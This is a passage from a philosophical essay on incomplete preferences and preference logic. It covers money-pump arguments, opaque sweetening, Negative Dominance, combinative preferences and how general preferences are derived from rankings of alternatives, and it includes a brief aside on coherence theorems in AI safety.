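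She could also keep to her plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach, which he called resolute choice, in 1990. It is usually controversial because it can require an agent to act against what she prefers when the time comes. It does not require that of the tenant, because she does not prefer A⁻ to B.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a general rule with the same effect: never choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. With the original two offers, a tenant who has turned down A cannot then take A⁻. With the series of four, she cannot take A⁻⁻ after refusing A⁻, or B⁻ after refusing B. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to A or B. Neither is worse than A⁻, and A is better, so under precaution she should now refuse.

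Thornley also argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against her preferences. If the rule excludes an option because she turned down something better, it also excludes anything worse than that option, which by transitivity is also worse than what she turned down. The rule therefore never makes her take a worse option in place of a better one. It could exclude everything still available, but an agent who knew what offers were coming would have avoided that position.

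The rule needs a change when outcomes depend on chance. Someone who reasonably turns down a sure $50 for a gamble and loses may find that every remaining option is worse than $50. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, avoids this problem by comparing plans instead of outcomes. The agent may follow any plan that is acceptable to her now, unless a plan open to her earlier was better. Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule never carry out a plan that was worse than another they could have chosen, even under uncertainty. For agents who replan at each step, the proof assumes that the probability of an event does not depend on what they plan to do after it. The proof does not need this assumption for agents who work backwards from their own later choices.

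Both rules violate separability. They forbid a tenant who turned down A to get B from taking A⁻, but allow a tenant who was given B to take it, even though both have the same preferences and options. Gustafsson objects that A is a sunk cost once it is gone, and that a rational agent ignores sunk costs. The online essay *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* criticizes this for effectively assuming that agents have no memory.

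Ignoring sunk costs is good advice when attending to them would make an agent choose something worse. Here it would not, because the tenant's preferences allow her to choose either B or A⁻. This does not establish that rationality requires her to remember A, and a forgetful tenant with gaps could still lose $10 a month. But a tenant with gaps can avoid the loss without ever acting against her preferences. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley likewise uses a puzzle about choosing between a scuba diving holiday and a safari to argue that agents with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time.

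Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that preferences are complete. If rationality permits preferential gaps, those axioms need new arguments.

The same issue has caused a dispute about artificial agents. Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose strategies worse than others available to it. Thornley argues that there are no such theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about worse strategies, and the complete class theorem, which is, assumes completeness and transitivity. Money-pump arguments are also about worse strategies, but they are not theorems, because they depend on premises that an advanced artificial agent might not satisfy. Some critics accept these points about the mathematics and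 object only that Thornley reads informal summaries of the theorems too literally.

### Whether the agent now acts on a complete ranking

A tenant who follows Petersen's rule can appear to have more complete preferences than she does. If she swaps A for B and then refuses A⁻, she chooses as someone with the complete ranking B ≻ A ≻ A⁻ would. One might suspect that the rule has in effect completed her preferences.

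Petersen denies this, because an agent's preferences can allow choices she does not make. If a mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water and starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but it could equally well have gone to the water. Similarly, the tenant could have kept A, and her choices would then have fitted a ranking with A at the top.

Unforeseen offers are harder to deal with. If she takes B, thinking the matter is closed, and the landlord then offers A⁻, the rule makes her refuse it, even though her preferences left that choice open. Petersen shows that this does not happen among options that she cannot rank against one another, as long as there is nothing she prefers to any of them. He also calculates a minimum number of options among which her choice will always stay open. That result assumes that comparability is transitive, which it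 isn't for most people with gaps. The tenant, for example, can compare b with a, and a with c, but not b with c.

John Wentworth objected, in a comment on Petersen's essay, that the rule only moves the completion of preferences to the beginning. The agent somehow picks a plan, and from then on behaves as though she had complete preferences that fit it. This doesn't show that gaps harm the agent, since behaving like someone with complete preferences is no loss. But it matters to someone who wants an agent to remain undecided, such as an engineer who wants a machine to have no preference about whether people switch it off.

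### Hare's opaque sweetening case

Gaps cause a different problem when the outcomes of a choice are uncertain. The agent may have to compare gambles whose outcomes she cannot rank, and it is not obvious which preferences between the gambles are reasonable.

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) describes someone who has no preference between A and B. This person prefers a slightly improved A⁺ to A and a slightly improved B⁺ to B, but still has no preference between A⁺ and B or between B⁺ and A. Such a person faces a puzzle called opaque sweetening. In Francis and Gustafsson's version, the options are careers as a lawyer and as a poet, and a fair coin flip determines which career each gamble brings.

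| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet, with $1 more pay | Lawyer, with $1 more pay |

We have reason to prefer the sweetened gamble because it offers the same chance of each career and an extra dollar either way. This reasoning applies stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if we can pair their equally likely outcomes so that each outcome of the first is at least as good as its partner and some are better. An agent with a set of utility functions will also prefer the sweetened gamble, since it has higher expected utility under every function that values the dollar.

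The case against requiring her to prefer the gamble with the extra dollar is that she knows she will not prefer its outcome, however the coin lands. If it lands heads, she does not prefer being a poet with an extra dollar to being a lawyer. If it lands tails, she does not prefer being a lawyer with an extra dollar to being a poet. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield and others have defended a principle that Francis and Gustafsson call statewise maximality. It says that if an agent may rationally lack a preference for one gamble's outcome over another's in every possible case, she may rationally lack a preference for the first gamble over the second.

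Francis and Gustafsson show that it is not always reasonable to defer to what one would think with full information, although this view appeals partly because doing so seems reasonable. Suppose one gamble adds sugar to a drink if a coin lands heads, and another adds it if the coin lands tails. Someone who likes sugar should be indifferent between the gambles before the toss, even though she knows that with full information she would prefer the result of one to the result of the other.

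Another argument for statewise maximality is that gambles matter only because of their outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson agree, but say that an agent with gaps cares about outcomes for particular reasons, in this case pay and fulfilment. The two gambles are equally good for fulfilment, because each gives an even chance of the more fulfilling career. The sweetened gamble is better for pay, so the agent has a reason to prefer it and no reason to prefer the other.

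They also argue directly, starting with a choice that involves no gaps. Suppose someone has no preference between an apple and an orange, but prefers either to poison. If a coin toss will give her an apple or poison, she should not care which side gives her which. The same goes for a toss between an orange and poison. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely cases.

| Gamble | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
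|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| G2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| G3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| G4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble after G1 swaps the poison with one of the fruits in the previous gamble and leaves the remaining case unchanged. By the sure-thing principle, she can ignore any case in which two gambles have the same outcome. She should therefore be indifferent between G1 and G2, G2 and G3, and G3 and G4, and so, by transitivity, between G1 and G4. But G1 and G4 both give poison in case 3, so if she ignores that case, they differ only in which of the other two cases gives the apple and which gives the orange. She should therefore not care which side of a coin gives the apple and which gives the orange.

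The same reasoning applies to the careers. The plain gamble is as good as one that makes her a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, and the sweetened gamble is better than that one however the coin lands. By transitivity, she should prefer the sweetened gamble to the plain one.

Someone who rejects this conclusion has to give up the sure-thing principle, give up transitivity, or say that it can matter which side of a fair coin brings the apple and which the poison. All of these seem harder to accept than preferring the sweetened gamble. Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, also argues for using stochastic dominance when some outcomes are not comparable.

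### Lederman's Negative Dominance

In Hare's case, the sweetened gamble offers improved versions of the same outcomes. The earlier example of three careers showed that a set of utility functions can also recommend a lottery when the agent prefers none of its outcomes to what she already has. Here X stands for law, Y for music and Z for teaching.

| Option | First utility function | Second utility function |
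|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 |
| Z | 4 | 4 |
| Even chance of X or Y | 5 | 5 |

She prefers the lottery to Z, although she prefers neither X nor Y to Z.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, finds this implausible because the agent's career will be X or Y, not the lottery itself, and she prefers neither X nor Y to Z. Lederman's axiom of Negative Dominance rules out such preferences by requiring that an agent who prefers one lottery to another also prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Every plausible theory of complete preferences satisfies this axiom.

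Negative Dominance allows an agent to prefer the sweetened gamble in Hare's case, since being a poet with an extra dollar is better than being a poet without one. An agent can therefore accept both stochastic dominance and Negative Dominance. But Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with the independence axiom when preferences have gaps of a common kind.

The proof concerns someone who likes apples and oranges. The pair (4, −2) means she gains four apples and loses two oranges, and (0, 0) means she keeps what she has. She prefers more of either fruit, but has a preferential gap between (0, 0) and (4, −2), and another between (0, 0) and (−2, 4). If a lottery affects only one kind of fruit, she values it the same as getting the average amount for certain.

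1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is as good as (0, 0). So is an even chance of gaining or losing four oranges.
2. By independence, tossing a coin to decide which of these gambles she faces is also as good as (0, 0). This gives equal chances of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
3. Now improve two outcomes, changing (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). By independence, she prefers the improved lottery to (0, 0).
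4. Its outcomes (4, 0) and (4, −4) differ only in oranges, so an even chance of them is as good as (4, −2). Similarly, an even chance of (0, 4) and (−4, 4) is as good as (−2, 4).
5. By independence, she therefore prefers an even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4) to (0, 0). But she prefers neither outcome to (0, 0), which violates Negative Dominance.

One response is to give up independence. Lederman constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance, and values a lottery at its average only if the agent can rank all its outcomes. One odd result is that the fruit lover is indifferent between keeping what she has and taking either the gamble on apples or the gamble on oranges, but is not indifferent between keeping what she has and tossing a coin to decide which gamble she faces. People sometimes violate independence because they value a guaranteed minimum, but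 Lederman does not see how that could explain this case, and says that violations like this one need a new justification.

One could also reject the assumption about lotteries on one kind of fruit. Replacing it with weaker assumptions, which allow for risk aversion and for each extra apple being worth less than the last, does not remove the conflict. If the assumption is dropped altogether, a set of utility functions can satisfy Negative Dominance. Lederman's example uses every function on which more fruit is never worse, including functions that depend only on whether the agent reaches some fixed number of each kind. The functions in such a large set seldom all rank two options the same way, so the agent would have many more preferential gaps.

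Manzini and Mariotti restrict preferential gaps by requiring that a mixture of options unranked with Z also be unranked with Z. Lederman objects that this treats the two fruits unequally, because someone who can't decide whether to give up oranges for apples would have to be able to decide whether to give up apples for oranges. Manzini and Mariotti's theory also relies on a principle that is stronger than Negative Dominance and forbids preferring the sweetened gamble in Hare's case.

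The remaining response, apart from denying that rational agents have gaps, is to reject Negative Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson support this response with an example of a choice between two job packages. One pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The other is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 with 30 days. Someone who values each extra dollar equally and each extra day of holiday equally, but has no exact rate of exchange between the two, would reasonably prefer the definite package, because the gamble is worse on average in both respects. Yet she might not prefer the definite package to either of the gamble's possible results.

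This seems the best response, at least for an agent who has gaps because they can't weigh one good against another. Lederman's point that people end up with a prize rather than a lottery resembles the argument for statewise maximality. But Lederman's theory keeps stochastic dominance, so Lederman has to reject that argument in Hare's case.

Rejecting Negative Dominance exposes the agent to another money pump. Suppose she has Z and can pay a fee, worth 0.1 under both functions, to exchange it for an even chance of X or Y. After the fee, the lottery is worth 4.9 under both functions, so she prefers it to Z. If the coin gives her X, she has (9.9, −0.1). If someone then offers to exchange X for Z without refunding the fee, her preferences permit her to accept, but she would end up with (3.9, 3.9), which is worse than what she started with. As with the two flats, she can avoid the loss by keeping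 to her plan. This doesn't require her to act against her preferences, because she does not prefer Z to X.

Maximality permits an agent to choose Z if X, Y and Z are her only options. But if she can also toss a coin between X and Y, she has a fourth option that she prefers to Z, so she should not choose Z.

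## Preferences between outcomes that can hold together

The flats, careers and gambles discussed so far exclude one another, but many of the preferences people state are between outcomes that can hold together. Someone who prefers a dog to a cat could have both. A review of Hansson's book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives the example of a voter who prefers a female president to a Republican one, although a president could be both.

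### What combinative preferences compare

Hansson counts a preference relation as combinative if any of its relata is compatible with another or includes another. The condition applies to the relation as a whole, not to individual comparisons. If we split the preferences of Hansson's music listener into two relations, one for ensemble size and one for period, both would be exclusionary. The terms overlap only when a single relation covers all four. We need such a relation to ask, as Hansson does, how she rates Baroque chamber music against Romantic orchestral music.

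We can't answer that question from her two stated preferences. Suppose she means that she prefers orchestral to chamber music from the same period, and Baroque to Romantic music for the same kind of ensemble. She then ranks Baroque orchestral music first and Romantic chamber music last. Baroque chamber music and Romantic orchestral music each have one feature she prefers and one she doesn't, like flats b and c.

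Logicians usually treat the things compared in combinative preferences as states of affairs, which they represent by sentences. A preference for a dog over a cat becomes a preference for p ("she has a dog") over q ("she has a cat"). Sentences can be negated with "not" and joined with "and" or "or", so the same relation can also compare having both animals with having neither. A list of flats has no such structure, since negating flat b does not give another flat.

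People also say that they prefer one thing to another, without mentioning any state of affairs. Georg Henrik von Wright, a Finnish philosopher who helped to found preference logic, thought that we usually explain such preferences in terms of states. Someone who prefers apples to pears, for example, may prefer tasting apples to tasting pears. In *Is preference primitive?*, Mulligan doubts that preferences between states always explain preferences between things. People asked why they would rather live in Sweden than in France may sensibly answer that they prefer Sweden to France, and then the preference between countries explains the preference between states. Even so, we usually need to know the state to understand what a preference means. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences gives the example of a consumer who prefers coffee to tea and wants to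 drink it, and a merchant who has the same preference but wants to stock it.

Logicians usually also assume that logically equivalent sentences can replace each other in statements of preference. On this assumption, if you prefer having a dog to having a cat, you also prefer not being without a dog to having a cat. Hansson makes this assumption throughout his book, though he shows that it has odd results. Suppose you would rather receive 100 tomorrow than 50. "You receive 100" is logically equivalent to "either you receive 100 and a robber takes all your money the day after, or you receive 100 and no robber does". The assumption therefore implies that you prefer the outcome described in the longer sentence to receiving 50, though it doesn't sound preferable when described that way.

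Hansson attributes this to the longer wording, which creates the impression that each of the two possibilities is better than receiving 50. We could avoid the problem by letting preferences depend on wording. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preference logic, the logician Dirk van Dalen described such a system in 1974 and called its semantics "irrational". Hansson thinks that giving up the exchange of equivalents would sacrifice too much simplicity and logical strength. The example gives little reason to accept that loss, since the robbery was just as possible when nobody mentioned it.

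### What "I prefer a dog to a cat" means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences gives three things that a speaker might mean by "I prefer a dog to a cat":

- She prefers a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog.
- She already has a cat, and prefers having both animals to having just the cat.
- She already has a dog, and prefers having just the dog to having both.

Whether the statement is true can depend on which of these she means. The table shows four possible rankings.

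| Ranking, best first | Dog only over cat only | Both over cat only | Dog only over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog only, cat only, both | True | False | True |
| Both, dog only, cat only | True | True | False |
| Both, cat only, dog only | False | True | False |
| Cat only, dog only, both | False | False | True |

The last two people like cats better than dogs. But each counts as preferring a dog to a cat in one of the columns, because one would welcome a dog as well as her cat and the other cannot stand having two animals. Those two columns are about whether a second animal would be welcome. Someone for whom both are true ranks "dog only" above "both" and "both" above "cat only", so by transitivity she ranks "dog only" above "cat only".

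In *The Logic of Preference* (1963), von Wright also starts from what the speaker already has, but he interprets the preference in terms of changes. The same encyclopedia's entry on preference logic lists his four starting situations, one for each combination of p and q. For the dog and the cat, they are as follows.

| She now has | "She prefers a dog to a cat" means that she would rather |
|---|---|
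| Both | Lose the cat and keep the dog than lose the dog and keep the cat |
| Only a dog | Stay as she is than exchange the dog for a cat |
| Only a cat | Exchange the cat for a dog than stay as she is |
| Neither | Get a dog and no cat than get a cat and no dog |

In every situation she ends up with either a dog and no cat or a cat and no dog. What she owns determines what she would have to do to satisfy her preference, but not which two results she is comparing. A cat owner who prefers dogs in von Wright's sense would therefore exchange her cat for a dog, whereas one who prefers dogs in the encyclopedia's second sense would keep her cat and add a dog.

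A person's preference is the same in all four situations only if she cares which animals she ends up with and not how she came to have them. A woman with no pets might prefer getting a dog to getting a cat, but refuse to exchange a cat she has had for five years for a dog. Von Wright could reply that "a dog, after giving away a cat she loved" is a different result from "a dog". That is reasonable, but it means her situation affects which results she is comparing.

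### The "p without q" translation

If all four situations involve the same two results, we can put those results into the meaning of the statement:

"p is better than q" means "p and not q is better than q and not p".

Halldén had already made this a postulate of his Theory A in 1957, along with a matching postulate for equal value, and von Wright made it one of his five principles of preference. Logicians call it conjunctive expansion. In *Everything Else Being Equal*, van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009) mention that the philosopher Héctor-Neri Castañeda connected the idea with St Paul's views on marriage. Paul wrote that it is better to marry than to burn with passion. He was presumably comparing people who marry and do not burn with people who burn and do not marry, leaving aside those who do both.

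The translation gives sensible results for many overlapping relata. The voter who would prefer a female president to a Republican one is comparing a woman who is not a Republican with a Republican who is not a woman. The translation changes nothing if two relata already exclude each other. For example, "orchestral and not chamber" describes the same pieces as "orchestral".

According to van Benthem and colleagues, the logician R. E. Jennings criticized the translation and concluded that it is a principle of choice rather than of preference. This is plausible, because when we choose between p and q, we usually give up one to get the other, so we can ignore the case in which both are true. But we also compare things that we are not choosing between. Suppose a mother has a son and a daughter who nearly always visit her together, and the son comes alone only when he is in trouble. Under the translation,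 she compares a visit from the daughter alone with a visit from the son alone, so she prefers her daughter's visit. But if she hears only that her son is coming, she will expect both of them, and this may be just as welcome as hearing that her daughter is coming. The translation therefore suits someone who can have only one of two things, but it is less suitable for comparing pieces of news, which is how Jeffrey's theory treats propositions.

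### When one outcome includes the other

The translation fails when p entails q. Suppose someone says that having a pet dog is better than having a pet. The translation turns this into "having a pet dog and no pet is better than having a pet and no pet dog". Nobody can have a pet dog without having a pet, so she would be comparing something impossible with having some other pet, such as a cat.

Strict preference is supposed to hold in only one direction, but van Benthem and colleagues note that it can hold in both when one of the outcomes compared is impossible, a point von Wright skims over. Suppose we count p as better than q when every case of p is better than every case of q. If there are no cases of p, there are no exceptions, so p counts as better than q, and by the same reasoning q counts as better than p. Since no one can have a dog without having a pet, having a dog would then be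 both better and worse than having a pet.

Hansson repairs the translation by dropping the "without" clause whenever it would make a relatum impossible. Till Gruene's 2004 review of *The Structure of Values and Norms* gives the definition. Hansson writes p/q for "p and, if possible, not q":

- If p does not entail q, then p/q is "p and not q".
- If p entails q, then p/q is simply p.

"p is better than q" now means that p/q is better than q/p, and "p is equal in value to q" means that p/q and q/p are equal in value.

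| Statement | "p without q" translation | Hansson's translation |
|---|---|---|
| A dog is better than a cat | A dog and no cat is better than a cat and no dog | The same |
| A dog is better than a pet | A dog and no pet (impossible) is better than a pet and no dog | A dog is better than a pet and no dog |
| A dog is equal in value to a dog | A dog and no dog (impossible) is equal in value to a dog and no dog (impossible) | A dog is equal in value to a dog |

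With the repair, the second statement means that a dog is better than any other kind of pet, which is what most people would intend by it. The third statement becomes trivially true, as it should be.

What counts as possible depends on the alternatives the agent is considering. Hansson's *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996) derives preferences between states of affairs from preferences over "contextually complete" alternatives, which are sets of sentences. According to a review of the paper, there must be at least two alternatives, each must be consistent, and if one contains a sentence, every other must contain that sentence or its negation. In this setting, p entails q if q holds in every alternative in which p holds, even if q does not follow from p by logic or the meanings of words.

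This makes the repair more general, but it can also make a statement's meaning change when an option is added. Suppose that every flat on the tenant's list with a balcony also has a lift, and that some flats have a lift and no balcony. "A balcony is better than a lift" then means that a balcony with a lift is better than a lift with no balcony. She will agree if she likes balconies at all, even if she cares much more about avoiding the stairs. The landlord now adds a fifth-floor flat with a balcony and no lift. The sentence now means that a balcony with no lift is better than a lift with no balcony, and she rejects it, although her tastes haven't changed. Hansson could reply that the sentence is strange to say of the original list, because nobody there has to give up a lift to get a balcony. Even if so, the repair is safer for dogs and pets, since no new option can include a dog without a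 pet, than for features that merely happen to go together.

### Whether redescription makes them unnecessary

A sceptic might ask why we need combinative preferences. The translation already replaces "a dog" and "a cat" with descriptions that exclude each other. We could go further and list every combination of the features that matter, so that "a dog and no cat" and "a dog and a cat" are separate items. Economists routinely do something similar when they describe a consumer's options as bundles that specify the quantity of each good. According to the older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, most economists implicitly assume that these bundles are mutually exclusive. The consumer will end up with exactly one bundle, so if she has ranked them all, she knows enough to choose, and a further preference for dogs over cats seems to add nothing.

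The usual reply is that people hold and state preferences before anyone has drawn up such a list. Hansson observes that informal discussions of preference often take a well-defined set of alternatives for granted, and that we have to specify the set only when we build a formal model. Drawing up the set may also be too much work. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations and 523,776 pairs to compare. If the alternatives are possible worlds, which settle every question, no one could deliberate about even one. The encyclopedia's older entry therefore suggests smaller alternatives that cover only the aspects the agent is actually considering.

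By itself, this reply does not refute the sceptic. It describes how people talk, and the sceptic can say that when people talk about dogs and cats, they are giving a partial description of how they rank the combinations. Hansson largely agrees about which preferences are basic. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews distinguishes two approaches:

- The aggregative approach gives value first to features, such as having a dog, and works out the value of a complete alternative from the features it contains.
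- The holistic approach gives value first to complete alternatives, and works out the value of a feature from the alternatives that contain it.

Hansson takes the holistic approach, which makes it easier to account for things whose value depends on what accompanies them. Someone may dislike gin on its own and tonic on its own but enjoy them together, so the value of the combination can't be the sum of fixed values for gin and tonic.

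It is also doubtful that people's preferences are fully formed before there is a list. Gruene takes an example from Rainer Trapp, in which someone would rather have cholera than cancer, but would rather have cancer in a world where cancer was curable and cholera was not. Her original preference holds if the alternatives assume medicine as it is, but fails if they include that other world. Gruene objects that Hansson's advice to cover only the aspects under consideration leaves the choice of alternatives vague and somewhat arbitrary. If the speaker has never considered which alternatives she means, there may be no definite answer to what she prefers. But this does not help the sceptic, who also has to decide which features to put on the list.

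A more serious difficulty for the sceptic is that redescription lists the alternatives without ranking them. If we divide the listener's music into four kinds, there are six pairs to compare. Her two statements settle five of them, if we assume transitivity and read each statement as holding the other feature fixed. Even this requires a way of turning a statement about orchestral music into statements about Baroque orchestral music and Romantic orchestral music. Someone who thinks that only the four kinds really have a ranking still needs an account of combinative preferences, because these are what the listener has expressed. To settle the sixth pair, we have to ask her a question she may never have considered.

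A single combinative preference can also cover many comparisons. If there are ten yes-or-no features, "I prefer a dog to a cat" covers 256 pairs of combinations, one for each way of fixing the other eight features.

The sceptic has a stronger case when the options are few and already known. A voter choosing among four named candidates can simply rank them. If she said that she would prefer a female president to a Republican one, but ranks a Republican man above a woman from another party, we would probably conclude that she had spoken loosely. But people often have to express their preferences before they know the options. A tenant who tells an agent what to look for cannot rank flats that have not yet come onto the market. She can only tell him that she prefers a balcony to a second bathroom, and he has to work out what this implies for flats that neither of them has seen.

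## Deriving combinative preferences from a ranking of alternatives

When the tenant tells her agent that she prefers a balcony to a second bathroom, he has to work out how she would rank particular flats. Hansson goes the other way, starting from a person's ranking of particular alternatives and asking which general statements about her preferences are true. Logicians call this lifting, because it extends a relation between single alternatives to a relation between sets of them. For example, "she has a dog" stands for the set of all alternatives in which she has one.

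There are many ways to lift a ranking, and they disagree even in very small cases.

### Different answers from one ranking

Suppose someone ranks four alternatives as both pets ≻ dog only ≻ cat only ≻ neither. Her ranking has no gaps and no ties. She has a dog in two of the alternatives ("both" and "dog only") and a cat in two ("both" and "cat only"). The table gives four rules for deciding whether p is at least as good as q, and what each implies about having a dog and having a cat.

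| p is at least as good as q if: | Dog at least as good as cat? | Cat at least as good as dog? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every p-alternative is at least as good as every q-alternative | No, "dog only" is worse than "both" | No, "cat only" is worse than "both" | Gap |
| For every q-alternative, some p-alternative is at least as good | Yes | Yes, "both" is at least as good as either dog alternative | Indifference |
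| For every p-alternative, some q-alternative is no better | Yes, "cat only" is no better than either | No, both dog alternatives are better than "cat only" | Dog preferred |
| Every "p without q" is at least as good as every "q without p" | Yes | No | Dog preferred |

Most people would say that she prefers a dog, since she would take one if she could have only one pet. Two of the rules do not give this result because the alternative "both" is in each set. Under the every–every rule in the top row, a dog is not even at least as good as a dog for her, because one of her dog alternatives is worse than the other.

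The next rule down compares only the best alternative on each side, provided that the ranking is complete and there are finitely many alternatives. It therefore treats any two things that are both true in her favourite alternative as equally good. If that alternative also includes a garden and a daily newspaper, she counts as indifferent between the garden and the newspaper, however little she cares about the news. The rule in the third row compares the worst alternatives instead. In 2021, Shi and Sun studied a rule that requires one side to be at least as good as the other in both comparisons. Logicians call this the Egli–Milner order. It also favours the dog here, because the best alternatives are the same and the worst dog alternative is better than the worst cat alternative.

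The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preference logic defines "p ≥ q" in two different ways, so anyone who looks up these rules should check which proposition the word "every" applies to. The entry first defines it to mean that for every q-alternative, some p-alternative is at least as good. It later says that for every p-alternative, some q-alternative is as good. Both definitions make the dog and the cat equal, but they give different results for having both pets and having neither. The first correctly makes having both at least as good as having neither, while the second makes having neither at least as good as having both.

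Van Benthem and colleagues avoid the problem by stating, for each rule, which proposition "every" and "some" apply to and which side is better. They list eight rules, which combine "every" and "some" in different orders with weak or strict comparisons, and note that the literature has not settled on one. They think von Wright had only one of the eight in mind, the rule that requires every p-alternative to be strictly better than every q-alternative. Von Wright also required everything else to be equal.

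Some rules give the same results when the ranking is complete but different results when it has gaps. Suppose flat a is no longer available and the tenant compares the set containing b and c with itself. For each flat in the set, the set contains a flat that is at least as good, namely that same flat. But no flat in the set is at least as good as every flat in it, because she has not ranked b and c. A rule that requires a single flat of this kind would therefore make the set incomparable with itself.

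### Why comparing every pair is too strict

In *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, the computer scientists Doyle and Wellman (1994) show that the every–every rule makes general statements of preference far too strong, even when the overlap is removed. They wanted people to be able to give a planning program general statements of this kind, since nobody can rank every possible outcome.

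Suppose someone says that well-paid jobs are at least as good as badly paid ones, and that jobs with short hours are at least as good as jobs with long hours. Under the rule, her statement about pay implies that any well-paid job with long hours is at least as good as any badly paid job with short hours. Her statement about hours implies the reverse. The two kinds of job are therefore equally good, so she contradicts herself if she adds that she prefers the well-paid job with long hours.

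Doyle and Wellman prove that this happens no matter how many features she mentions, as long as none of them entails another. Alternatives with all the good features come at the top, alternatives with none come at the bottom, and everything in between is tied. But she surely meant only that a well-paid job is better than one that isn't if the hours and everything else are the same, so we should compare only some of the pairs.

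### Hansson's general format

Hansson's method for deriving preferences leaves open which pairs to compare. Suppose the person with the pets is also thinking about whether her home will have a garden. As the review of *What is ceteris paribus preference?* sets it out, the method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of contextually complete alternatives, in which any question that one alternative answers is answered by all the others. Here there are eight, and each states whether she has a dog, a cat and a garden.
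2. Take her preference relation ≽ over these alternatives.
3. Replace "a dog" with "a dog and no cat", and "a cat" with "a cat and no dog". If one of the replacements were impossible, Hansson's repair would drop its "and no" clause.
4. List every pair ⟨A, B⟩ in which A has a dog and no cat, and B has a cat and no dog. Each of A and B may or may not have a garden, so there are four pairs.
5. Apply a representation function f, which selects the pairs that are relevant to the comparison.
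6. Count a dog as at least as good as a cat, written p ≽_f q, exactly when A ≽ B for every selected pair.

One contrary pair makes the statement false. Strict preference is defined as usual, so p is strictly better than q when p ≽_f q holds and q ≽_f p does not. If f selects the same pairs whichever proposition comes first, she strictly prefers a dog when the dog alternative is at least as good in every selected pair and better in at least one. She may be indifferent between the alternatives in every other pair.

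If f selects all four pairs, the result is the every–every rule with the overlap removed. If it selects only the two pairs in which A and B match on the garden, the result is a ceteris paribus preference, one with everything else held equal. The difference grows quickly as features are added. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 65,536 pairs, and only 256 of them hold the other eight features fixed.

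### Small alternatives instead of possible worlds

Earlier logicians, including Nicholas Rescher and von Wright in his later work, mostly derived combinative preferences from a ranking of possible worlds. Hansson argues that contextually complete alternatives give a more plausible account of ceteris paribus preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences connects this idea with Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality, which studies how people with limited time and attention make decisions.

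Limited attention is one reason to prefer small alternatives. Another is that a preference holds only if every selected pair supports it, and each new aspect of the alternatives adds pairs that might not. Possible worlds include every possible aspect, so one unusual world is enough to defeat a preference, as with cholera and cancer. If dogs carry a fatal disease in some worlds and cats do not, hardly anyone counts as preferring a dog to a cat.

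The condition "everything else being equal" does not exclude the disease. The encyclopedia's entry on preference logic describes a man who prefers red wine to white, though not if the red is poisoned and the white is not. The equality condition helps in this case, because we can require both glasses to be poisoned or neither. But in a world where only red wine is ever poisoned, we cannot hold that fact fixed and still give him a choice between equally safe glasses. To exclude such worlds, we have to interpret "ceteris paribus" as "everything else being normal", which van Benthem and colleagues treat as a separate meaning. Contextually complete alternatives have much the same effect, because people seldom consider abnormal possibilities in ordinary decisions.

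The drawback is that a person's general preferences can change with the alternatives she considers, even if she has not changed her mind about any particular case, as in the example of the balcony and the lift.

### How similarity selects the pairs

Hansson (2001), in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, explains the ceteris paribus reading with an example. When he and his wife were choosing a table for their living room, he told her that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that a round table was better than a square table that did not differ significantly from it in height, wood, finish, price and so on, not that any round table was better than any square one. The representation function should therefore match each alternative containing p with the alternatives containing q that are otherwise as similar to it as possible.

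If we measure the similarity of two alternatives in the pet example by counting the features on which they agree, the count depends on how we describe them. Suppose we describe a home by whether it has a dog and whether it is "matched", where a matched home has both a dog and a garden or has neither. These two features distinguish the same four homes as "dog" and "garden" do. But if we change only the dog and keep the home matched, we compare a home that has a dog and a garden with a home that has neither.

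"Matched" is an artificial feature, but nothing in logic makes it less basic than "garden". Hansson therefore treats similarity as further information that we supply, instead of trying to define it by counting sentences. We supply it as a relation between four alternatives, of the form "A is at least as similar to B as C is to D". He studies the logic of this relation but does not explain how anyone would measure it. This omission is probably harmless for tables and pets, because people agree well enough about what is similar to what. It matters more when people disagree, for example about whether the closest match for a flat in a different city is one at the same rent or one of the same size.

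Doyle and Wellman sort alternatives into classes whose members are "the same, other things equal", and compare only alternatives in the same class, so they don't need degrees of similarity. The classes can change with the statement under discussion. For example, when we compare a dog with a cat, homes with a garden form one class and homes without a garden form another. Van Benthem and colleagues make the choice of classes explicit by attaching to each preference a list of sentences whose truth values must stay the same.

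These methods require an exact match, so a class may contain no pairs to compare. For example, there are no matching pairs if every home with a dog has a garden and no home with a cat has one. "A dog is at least as good as a cat" is then true because no pair contradicts it, and the reverse is true for the same reason. The two pets therefore count as equally good, whatever she thinks of them. Hansson's "as similar as possible" criterion avoids this by selecting the most similar pair available.

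### Gaps that come from a complete ranking

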